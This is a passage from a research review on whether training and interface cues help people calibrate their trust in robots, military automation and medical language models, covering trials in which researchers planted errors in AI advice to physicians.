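Nikolaidis and Shah used entropy to measure the robot's uncertainty about what the person would do next. For one situation, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the person's possible actions, where *p* is the probability the robot assigns to each. If the robot considers all three screw positions equally likely, its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it gives one position a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, its uncertainty falls to about 0.57 bits. They averaged entropy over situations, weighted by how often each arose. Among the 28 participants who kept the same preference throughout, the robot's uncertainty fell significantly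 more with cross-training than with ratings.

Afterwards, participants marked what they thought the robot should do at each stage of the task. The robot's plan matched 96% of these choices after cross-training and 75% after training with ratings. Participants then did the task with the real robot. Those who had cross-trained agreed more strongly that they trusted the robot "to do the right thing at the right time", averaging 3.84 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for those who had trained with ratings.

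The cross-trained group also did the real task more smoothly. The researchers compared only the 20 participants who had the same preference, which was to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one. In the cross-trained group, person and robot moved at the same time for 5.44 seconds on average, compared with 3.18 seconds in the ratings group. The cross-trained participants spent 7.19 seconds waiting, compared with 10.17. That is a decrease of 29%, though the paper reports it as 41%, which is how much longer the ratings group waited. Some people in the ratings group stood back while the robot moved, which suggests that they were less sure what it would do.

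In the survey, the two groups felt about equally comfortable working close to Abbie, equally responsible for what went well, and equally convinced that they and the robot shared the same goals. The researchers did not compare how fast the groups finished the task. They could not measure training time reliably, although swapping roles seemed to take slightly longer.

These are good results for joint training, but they mainly show that the robot learned more about the person. The 96% figure measures how well the robot's plan fitted the participant's wishes, not how well the participant could predict the robot's mistakes. Cross-trained participants' higher trust may have been well calibrated, since their robot did what they wanted more often, but no participant had to recognise a situation in which Abbie would fail. The two groups also used different learning programs, and demonstrating an action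 gives a robot more information than rating one, so swapping roles may not explain all of the improvement.

*This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a master's thesis by a US Marine Corps officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, reports a field experiment in which 40 participants played a video game before working with a small ground vehicle. One group learned in the game what the vehicle could do. The other "trained" its behaviour, and spent significantly longer playing. When the participants then worked with a real vehicle while doing a second task, the groups did not differ significantly in indicators of trust or in how well they did the second task. Yurkovich saw a trend in the participants' choices between autonomous and remote control, and suggests that people may prefer a robot they have trained themselves. Such a preference would make soldiers more likely to use the robot, but it would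 not show that they know its limits.

### Trust and accuracy in two flight simulators

Two more recent studies put people in charge of several uncrewed aircraft and varied how good the machine's advice was. They did not compare kinds of training, but they show how people trust the machine without special training, and so what joint training would have to improve.

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 28 people used drones to find tornado survivors in a simulated Houston and bring them supplies. The system suggested flight paths. Every three minutes, the researchers switched between good and poor suggestions without telling participants. Some of the poor ones led through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could look at a suggested path before accepting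 it, and did so for 81% of the sets of suggestions. They also rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each 12-minute mission.

After looking, participants accepted good suggestions nearly three times as often as poor ones. This is evidence that their behaviour had some resolution, although they still accepted some poor paths. When a mission began with poor suggestions, they rejected more of the good ones that followed. Their trust ratings did not correlate meaningfully with how well they did the task.

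*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment in an F-16 simulator. Fourteen military pilots and fourteen people with almost no flying experience each commanded four uncrewed combat aircraft on missions against enemy air defences. The aircraft combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each of five possible targets. A score above 80% meant that the system classified the target as real, and participants had to attack real targets and ignore decoys. They could look up each aircraft's own data to check the combined score, and they learned afterwards whether each decision had been right.

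Trust broadly followed the accuracy of the recommendations. It averaged 3.82 out of 5 in the two missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in the two with mostly bad ones. But lower trust did not fully protect participants, who still identified targets less accurately when the recommendations were bad. Scielzo and Lin also report that the recommendations' accuracy at the start of a mission set the level of trust, which did not change significantly when that accuracy changed later.

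If that is right, it matters for training, because a crew that first meets a machine when it is performing well may go on trusting it after conditions have changed. That would also be an example of poor resolution. But the evidence is shaky. Scielzo and Lin compared average trust across whole missions, which is a poor way to detect a change within one, and each mission had only five targets. The paper also describes the missions inconsistently. In the text, one mission starts with good recommendations and ends with bad ones, but the table of missions lists it as inaccurate throughout.

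People already lower their trust in a machine when it performs badly and they find out soon afterwards. The two studies suggest a different aim for joint training, because people seem to need practice in noticing when performance changes partway through a mission and recognising the conditions that cause it. In both simulators, the researchers changed the quality of advice on a set schedule, so no observable condition signalled the change. A study of training would need to tie the errors to something crews could observe, such as enemy jamming, and count separately how often crews followed good and bad advice.

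### From the simulator to real aircraft

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is the best-established case of fighter pilots sharing control with an automated system. The US Air Force began fielding it in 2014. When the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, it takes over, pulls the aircraft up, and hands back control. Air Force researchers have surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots about their trust in it.

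Such surveys can show whether pilots accept the system, but they are a limited guide to whether pilots' trust matches what it can do. The system acts only in the last moments before a crash, so pilots mainly choose whether to leave it on, whereas a Patriot crew judges its system's advice case by case. A pilot who leaves the system on and never comes close to the ground has accepted it, but may still be wrong about which crashes it can prevent.

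*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* warns that if a system infers that the pilot is overloaded and abruptly takes over, it could surprise the pilot and reduce later reliance on the system. The paper recommends using rules and scenario-specific training to settle in advance who has authority when. Joint rehearsal suits this well because it lets a pilot experience a takeover before one happens unexpectedly. The paper is a proposal and did not test such training.

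The X-62A is a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. In 2023 it flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board who could take control. The flights were part of the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to Scielzo and Lin, the programme assessed trust from eye-tracking data and from how pilots used the interface to the AI pilot.

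These measures record behaviour, so they are more informative than a questionnaire. A pilot who keeps looking at the AI's display is probably checking on it, and one who attends to other work is probably relying on it. But to judge whether pilots' trust is well calibrated, researchers would also need to know how often the AI makes mistakes in that kind of manoeuvre, and whether pilots check more when mistakes are more likely.

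Ground forces have tried similar measurements in live exercises. Brewer, Baker and colleagues describe a 2020 US Army experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. Crews in one vehicle worked with armed uncrewed vehicles in live-fire gunnery and tactical exercises. The researchers recorded gunnery scores and measured team trust to study how the crews worked together. A crew with good gunnery scores can operate the machine in the conditions of the exercise, but might still rely on it in conditions where it aims badly.

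The US Air Force is preparing pilots to fly alongside uncrewed combat aircraft, and prototypes from two manufacturers made their first flights in 2025. This would be a good opportunity to test joint training, since the Air Force has to train every crew from scratch and could vary the method. Scielzo and Lin wrote in 2025 that training for such teams still lacked defined skills, standards of proficiency and effective environments for rehearsing missions. Their study and that of Hartzler and colleagues measured trust and performance, but neither tested whether rehearsing with the machines makes trust better match the machines' reliability.

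### What US policy requires of operators

Some weapons training is compulsory. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The Defense Science Board explains that the original directive did not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but required a more rigorous review of them and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The directive also covered weapons that can select and attack targets while supervised by a person who can stop them, a description that fits Patriot in automatic mode.

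The directive requires the military services to train operators and commanders to understand how a system's autonomy works, what it can do and what its limits are. The training must reflect realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do to the system, and the services must review it periodically. They must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in the doctrine and procedures for using it.

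The directive turns something close to the Air Force hypothesis into a rule. It makes knowledge of the trust envelope an official aim of training, and its mention of realistic conditions favours practice over lectures. But it leaves the services to decide how operators should acquire this knowledge and how to check that they have it. It does not specify joint rehearsal, a minimum number of staged failures, or a test in which operators must predict when the system will go wrong.

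The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was fully trained by the Army's standards of the time, so a training certificate is weak evidence that a crew understands its system. A stricter rule would require each crew to show, in exercises it has not seen before, that it accepts the system's correct classifications and rejects the wrong ones. The services would then have to record when crews accept or reject a classification, and the records would also help them assess whether joint training works.

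## Physicians trained to use language models

Three randomised trials in Pakistan studied physicians who had taken a course on language models. The trials come closer than US policy on autonomous weapons to testing whether trained users notice a system's errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist, and Ayesha Ali, an economist, ran them with colleagues from Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) and several hospitals. The physicians read descriptions of patients, called vignettes, and gave their likely diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the next steps. Their scores were much higher with a language model than without one, but fell when the researchers put errors into the model's advice.

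### Twenty hours of AI literacy

According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which reports the second trial, the AI-literacy course lasted 20 hours and covered what language models can do, prompt engineering (wording a request so that the model answers it well) and critical evaluation of the output. LUMS, in a news article about the first trial, adds that physicians learned to recognise when AI gets things wrong.

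The course included some practice. The second trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required at least ten hours of instruction, including hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content. But none of these descriptions mentions failure exposure, such as planted errors followed by feedback on the ones physicians missed. "Evaluating content" could mean following a checklist or looking for the flaw in a convincing diagnosis, and the AutoCAMS experiments suggest that the two would have very different effects.

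### Trained physicians with and without GPT-4o

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Sixty licensed physicians took the course and then had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Half could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as their usual resources. The others could use the medical database PubMed, Google without its AI summaries, and anything else except a language model, according to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning*.

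Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case, so extra time does not explain the GPT-4o group's higher scores.

The paper concludes that the result underlines a "critical need for AI education". That may be true, but the trial did not test it, because both groups had taken the course. The 27.5 points measure how much GPT-4o helped trained physicians, and it might have helped untrained ones just as much.

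Comparison with an earlier American trial offers only weak evidence that the course helped the Pakistani physicians. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians access to GPT-4 without a similar course, and it hardly helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it. But the two trials used different models, cases and physicians. The American control group also had much less room to improve, since a perfect score would have been only 26 points above its median, which is less than the Pakistani physicians gained.

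GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who were using it, so on average they would probably have done better by copying its answers. These physicians did not use all the help the model could give, whether because they rejected good advice, asked poor questions or never consulted it on some cases.

LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, and Qazi says that these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seemed to have missed. If the pattern holds up, a course could teach it as part of the model's trust envelope, much as an instructor could tell the ship operator about fog. But the researchers noticed it in a secondary analysis, and nobody has tested whether physicians who know about it make better decisions.

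### Three planted errors

The second trial, published in *NEJM AI*, tested how incorrect advice affects physicians' diagnoses. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians who had completed the 20-hour course each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases. All of them could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which were unaltered for 22 of the physicians. For the other 22, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the registration, these errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should be able to identify them.

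Physicians could choose whether to use the recommendations, and about 70% of participants in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication that summarises research for doctors. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The average score for the first-choice diagnosis was also lower with flawed advice, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%.

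These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations because they include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on each case with flawed advice. The drop was presumably larger for physicians who read the flawed advice, since the average includes physicians who never looked at it.

The scoring also gave partial credit. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration of the trial, awards points for plausible alternative diagnoses, for findings that support or oppose them, and for sensible next steps. A physician could rank the wrong disease first and still earn a good part of the points, so a loss of 28 points doesn't mean that 28% of physicians followed the bad advice.

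Physicians who followed the flawed advice made commission errors, as many of the AutoCAMS students had. The physicians had far more expertise in their task than the students had in theirs, and they had recently spent 20 hours learning about the tool, but many were still misled.

### Whether the course had any effect

The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on average over the six cases instead of 14, the course halved the loss. If they would also have lost 14, it had no effect. If they would have lost only 7, it doubled the loss, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the model. The published result is equally compatible with all three. Sánchez also notes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

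Testing whether training changes the harm done by bad advice would require four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with sound or flawed advice. The LUMS researchers planned for 50 physicians, which they calculated was enough to detect an 8-point difference between two groups. The four-group trial would have to compare two such differences, and with the same number of physicians, that comparison would have twice the margin of error. Detecting an 8-point change in the harm would therefore take roughly four times as many physicians, or about 200.

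The trial also had no group working without the model, so it could only compare bad advice with good advice. This makes "automation bias" harder to establish than the paper suggests. For example, if physicians score 60% on their own and 90% with good advice, those who spot all three planted errors and rely on their own judgement will score 60% on those cases and 90% on the rest, averaging 75%. That is 15 points below colleagues who had good advice throughout, even though the errors never misled them. In the real trial some physicians surely did follow the errors, but part of the 14-point difference may come from the lack of good advice on those three cases.

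### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a related objection in a reply to the trial, arguing that the result looks like the ordinary effect of wrong information. People given false information about a case tend to reason less well about it, and the trial does not show that it mattered whether the information came from a machine.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice impaired their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. If that holds generally, physicians in the Pakistani trial may have trusted AI no more than they would a human expert, so a course would have had no special trust in AI to correct.

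The content of a course should depend on whether physicians make wrong diagnoses because they trust machines too much or because they follow a language model's advice as they would anyone's. Lessons on how language models work would do little for physicians who have trouble judging advice from anybody. They might gain more from practice in forming their own diagnosis first, then looking for findings that count against the advice.

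It may also have been reasonable for them to follow the model. In the first trial, GPT-4o did better alone than the physicians using it. A physician who knows this and cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones will usually do well to defer. In the second trial, half of the recommendations shown to one group had been made wrong, so deferring failed. The physicians were much like the ship operator who doesn't know about fog. Together the two trials suggest a lack of resolution, since trained physicians relied too little on the model's good advice and too much on its bad advice.

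Checking the model's sources is an obvious way to tell the two apart, and an obvious thing for a course to recommend. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model that cited sources. They also judged whether each source supported the model's answer. The revealing cases are those in which the physician and the model had disagreed:

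| The model's answer | No cited source seemed to support it | At least one cited source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model was right | Physicians switched to it 34% of the time | Physicians switched to it 77% of the time |
| Model was wrong | Physicians resisted it 92% of the time | Physicians resisted it 35% of the time |

Physicians were more willing to accept the model's answers when citations seemed to support them, whether the answers were right or wrong. The researchers did not assign this support at random, so answers with and without it may have differed in other ways, such as plausibility. Even so, a physician who has learned to check citations, and does so carefully, can become more confident in a wrong answer.

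### Radiologists who began with ten correct suggestions

Sánchez describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

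| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the machine's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experience in reading mammograms gives radiologists their own judgment to compare with the machine's suggestion, but it is not enough for them to recognize when the suggestion needs checking.

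The ten correct suggestions amounted to a short practice session in which the aid never failed, and the radiologists then relied on an aid that was wrong 30% of the time. This fits the idea that flawless practice teaches people to trust a system too much, as happened with the AutoCAMS students whose aid had worked perfectly in training. But Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison group that saw errors in the first ten mammograms or skipped those mammograms. Radiologists might have followed the wrong suggestions just as often without the flawless start, because they expected a new AI product to be good or were unsure of the images. The AutoCAMS experiments are better evidence on this point because they varied what people experienced in practice.

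The figures are also a poor guide to ordinary screening, because real systems are wrong much less often and no patient's treatment depended on these readings. As in the Pakistani trial, the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of a right suggestion. That probably doesn't explain most of the drop, though, since it would mean that inexperienced radiologists rate only about a fifth of these mammograms correctly on their own.

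Radiologists make omission errors as well. Sánchez reports that in an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed was 71% when they read without it and 39% with it. A course that taught radiologists only to question the AI's suggestions would not prepare them for these cases, in which the AI makes no suggestion.

### Medical students and other courses without a control group

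In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) describe an exercise for second-year medical students. The students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then received a patient's case in a web application. They ranked their possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

Of 185 students who had just attended a lecture on the limits of AI, 65 became more accurate after using the AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups gave the AI higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but their ratings did not indicate that they knew whether the change was for the better.

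Students who had done worst at first improved the most. This may be partly a statistical effect, because people with unusually low scores tend to do better on a second attempt whatever happens in between, and they have the most room to improve. Every student attended the lecture, so its effect cannot be determined from this exercise. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such teaching with practice cases and a discussion led by faculty. This is sensible, and the discussion could give students the feedback they need to learn which changes were mistakes.

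Other evaluations of short courses have similar gaps. Qunaibi and colleagues (2026) tested 326 physicians before and after a 90-minute course, but the physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so the study cannot separate the effect of the course from the effect of the model. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which hospital residents (doctors in specialist training) prompted a language model about a fictional patient, compared its answers and learned a method for appraising them. The share who felt confident in appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. The researchers did not test whether residents caught more errors, and the workshop could do harm if it raised their confidence without improving their skill.

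There appears to be no trial that randomly assigned clinicians to take an AI-literacy course or not and then measured how they handled wrong advice. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found one randomised trial relevant to whether training protects physicians from bad advice, the Pakistani trial, which had no untrained group. This gap is odd, since AI-literacy courses are inexpensive and hospitals can easily create a comparison group by giving half of their staff the course a few months later.

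Using AI every day gives physicians practice with it, but may also weaken the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, a change in patients or workload could also explain the drop. If the AI did cause it, more practice with the system would leave doctors less able to take over when it fails, however well they understood its limits.

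### A traffic light for each recommendation

In the third Pakistani trial, the researchers varied what physicians saw instead of what they had learned. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, this time for everyone. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a rating and coloured light for each recommendation.

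According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the program sets the light's color by averaging the confidence ratings that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) give the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and turn the light red.

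Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This does not show that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the second trial, because the third trial used a different model and did not measure a loss of its own, since none of its physicians had sound advice throughout. The 7.6 points are also an average over all six cases, so physicians may have rejected more of the wrong advice, accepted more of the right advice, or both.

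The accuracy figure addresses calibration, since physicians can use it to judge how far to trust ChatGPT in general. The light addresses resolution by marking which recommendation to doubt. Every physician who saw one cue also saw the other, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The light seems more likely to explain the trial's result, because a general figure gives no reason to treat one case differently from the next.

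This is some evidence that poor understanding comes from poor displays rather than poor training. All the physicians had received at least ten hours of instruction, and adding information to the screen still improved their decisions. The instruction may still have been useful, since untrained physicians might have misread or ignored the lights.

The planted errors may have made the light seem more reliable than it would be in a hospital. Researchers, not ChatGPT, had introduced these errors, so other models would have a good chance of detecting them. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, similar models may well share it, particularly if they were trained on much the same material. One of the three raters was the model that had produced the original advice. A shared mistake could turn the light green, and a physician who had come to rely on the light would then have less reason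 to look for the error.

People also ignore such cues. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight French pathologists examined 115 biopsy slides from the larynx, with and without an AI system. They had a video tutorial and a written guide, and the screen labelled the AI's confidence in each prediction as high or low. Overall, the AI helped, raising the share of invasive cancers they identified from 82.7% to 88.8%.

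But in 19 readings, involving only six slides, the pathologist and the AI both missed an invasive cancer. The AI's confidence was low on all six slides. In five of the 19 readings, the same pathologist had recognised the cancer when reading without the AI. Less experienced pathologists accepted some badly wrong predictions despite the low scores, while two head-and-neck specialists made less serious mistakes on such slides. With so few people and slides, the study gives little evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that a correct warning on the screen and instructions for using the system sometimes don't prevent these mistakes.

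### Stronger models and rarer errors

The first two Pakistani trials used GPT-4o and the third used ChatGPT-5.1. AI companies have since released stronger models than either, and even models that came soon after GPT-4o diagnose well. JMIR reports on a Harvard- and Stanford-led study of OpenAI's o1 series, which works through a problem in steps before answering. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at the first assessment in 67.1% of 76 emergency cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians.

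Better models probably increase the average benefit of AI advice, and they make the first trial's figures out of date. The second trial's result depends less on how good GPT-4o was, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A wrong but convincing recommendation from a newer model could mislead a physician in the same way, though this would happen less often.

When errors are rarer, physicians also have fewer chances to learn from them and better reasons to defer to the model. The errors that remain may be ones physicians could not have caught. In that situation, teaching them to be more sceptical in general would do more harm than good.

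Hospitals can collect errors that individual physicians rarely see. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* proposes that residents and their teachers review cases in which the AI disagreed with expert readings, discuss whether to accept or override it, and record their reasons in a log. This is closer to failure exposure than anything in the published descriptions of the 20-hour course, because the errors are real and the residents learn the right answer. It would work best if the cases also included disagreements in which the AI was right. Otherwise, residents might learn to override the AI whenever they disagreed with it.

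## Learning from examples where an AI model goes wrong

A hospital that collects its AI system's errors still has to decide which ones to show its staff. A random sample would include many one-off mistakes and many that doctors already catch. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore developed algorithms that choose the examples, so that a short course can teach people where a particular model is weak.

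### Nine examples and a rule in the learner's own words

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) starts from the theory that people deciding whether to rely on an AI recall similar cases and do what would have worked then. If no similar case comes to mind, they fall back on what they already believed about the AI. Each teaching example would then change behaviour only in cases that resemble it, so the examples should cover the areas where people's existing habits do the most harm.

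In the experiment, people recruited online answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to an AI whose answer they could not see. The researchers simulated an AI that was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty participants worked through nine teaching examples. After each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two related examples, then wrote a rule about when to trust the AI.

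Only 25 of the 50 participants in the taught group wrote accurate rules. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. Participants with accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test questions, and the rest scored 53.5, though people who write accurate rules may also read more carefully. Overall, the taught group did about as well as an untaught group that could see the AI's answers (58.2 and 57.6).

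Even participants with accurate rules applied them badly. The AI scored an average of 53.4 on the questions they handed to it, not much above its overall score of 46.7. If they had followed their rules, the AI would have answered nearly all of those questions correctly. Their rules were on the screen throughout the test, so they had not forgotten them. They may have had trouble telling which topic a passage belonged to.

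### How the algorithm finds and describes weak spots

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses software to describe the pattern, since half the learners could not describe it themselves. The method, IntegrAI, first needs data on how people do the task alone and when they choose to rely on the AI. The researchers can then work out, for each case, whether relying on the AI would have been the better choice.

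The software converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It then searches for a group of similar cases, called a region, where a single instruction ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") would reduce errors the most. For example, if people make 35 errors in a region with their present habits and would make 20 by always using the AI, the instruction "use the AI" would reduce errors by 15. The region must not be too small or too large, and the instruction must suit most of the cases in it.

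The software searches for regions one at a time, on the assumption that people will follow the new instruction in each region already found. It may therefore skip the region where the AI performs worst if people already ignore the AI there.

A language model then describes the region, using 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The software looks for cases that the description fits wrongly, and the language model revises the text. For a set of images of empty highways at night, the first description didn't say that there were no cars, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After comparing the set with a busy city street, the language model wrote a better description, of a "clear and uncongested highway".

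Each region becomes a lesson in which the learner tries a case with the AI's help and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the instruction, more examples, and how often people and the AI are right in that region. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, participants decided whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that OpenAI has long since replaced. For each case, some participants also saw the software's recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

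| Condition | Traffic lights: correct answers | Exam questions: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Everyone had already read a card describing the AI and its accuracy on several kinds of image, so this gain was in addition to any benefit from the card. But parts of the card were hard to use. It gave the AI's accuracy as 62% for images containing one to four traffic lights, which is little help to someone trying to find out whether there are any, whereas a condition such as a highway at night is easier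 to recognise.

A simpler course, which used another algorithm's regions and left out the descriptions, produced 80.4% accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues take this as evidence that their lessons did more than familiarise people with the task. However, the 2.2-point difference between the courses could be due to chance.

The lessons did not help with the exam questions. GPT-3.5-turbo was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so participants who recognised a likely error often could not supply the right answer. The model's explanations also sometimes showed signs of uncertainty, which participants could notice without the lessons. Recommendations without lessons seemed to make matters worse, though the result was only weakly significant.

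### Why the lessons failed with a language model

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined each stage of the method to find out why it had failed on the exam questions. They first asked whether language models have weak spots worth teaching, and judged each group of questions by two numbers:

- Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group.
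- The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

If a model makes 200 errors in all and gets 30 of 90 fraction problems wrong, fractions have a coverage of 15% (30 of 200 errors) and an error ratio of 0.5 (30 wrong answers to 60 right). Stringham and colleagues treated an error ratio of at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three, as high enough to justify teaching the pattern.

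On school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, with 11.2% of its errors. Someone who learned to recognize that group perfectly would still have no warning of nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Better models may therefore leave less that can be taught as simple rules, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

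The software's descriptions were a more likely reason for the failure. IntegrAI's descriptions never averaged more than 3.25 on a five-point scale of how well they matched the known weak spots. Descriptions that scored around 3 often left out something important. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

Stringham and colleagues also argued that accuracy was the wrong measure of whether people had learned. They asked 20 people, mainly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the AI on each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating the model's failures. The descriptions could apparently improve people's understanding even though they had not improved people's answers, but no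 comparison group judged the questions twice without studying the descriptions.

The lessons also misled people about some subjects. Accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 50% to 8% on machine-learning questions and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied descriptions that did not fit. On questions that matched none of the weak spots taught in the lessons, accuracy rose from zero to 63%. The lessons may therefore have changed people's general willingness to use the model as well as their knowledge of its limits.

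### Telling lay users that a skin-cancer model is fragile

An app developer may have time to give users only a short introduction. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of short introductions on 418 people in the United Kingdom, who judged an AI system's predictions about whether skin lesions were cancerous. Before starting, participants saw no example predictions, two confident ones, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

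Each participant then rated 15 predictions for trust and likely accuracy. Whether the introductory examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. Compared with showing no examples, disclosing the model's fragility had a small effect on ratings of individual predictions, but the effect was inconsistent across measures. Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 predictions.

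This is weak evidence against teaching people a model's limits. Participants were warned that the model was fragile, but not told which of the 15 predictions to doubt. They also never learned the correct diagnoses, so they had no feedback to learn from, like some participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases participants saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust ratings matched the model's accuracy, while the introduction explained about 3%. But the model's accuracy differed between the sets, so this match would have varied even if everyone had given the same ratings. The cases and the introduction mattered about equally for the trust ratings themselves, with the cases explaining 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

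### Beliefs that carry over to the next task

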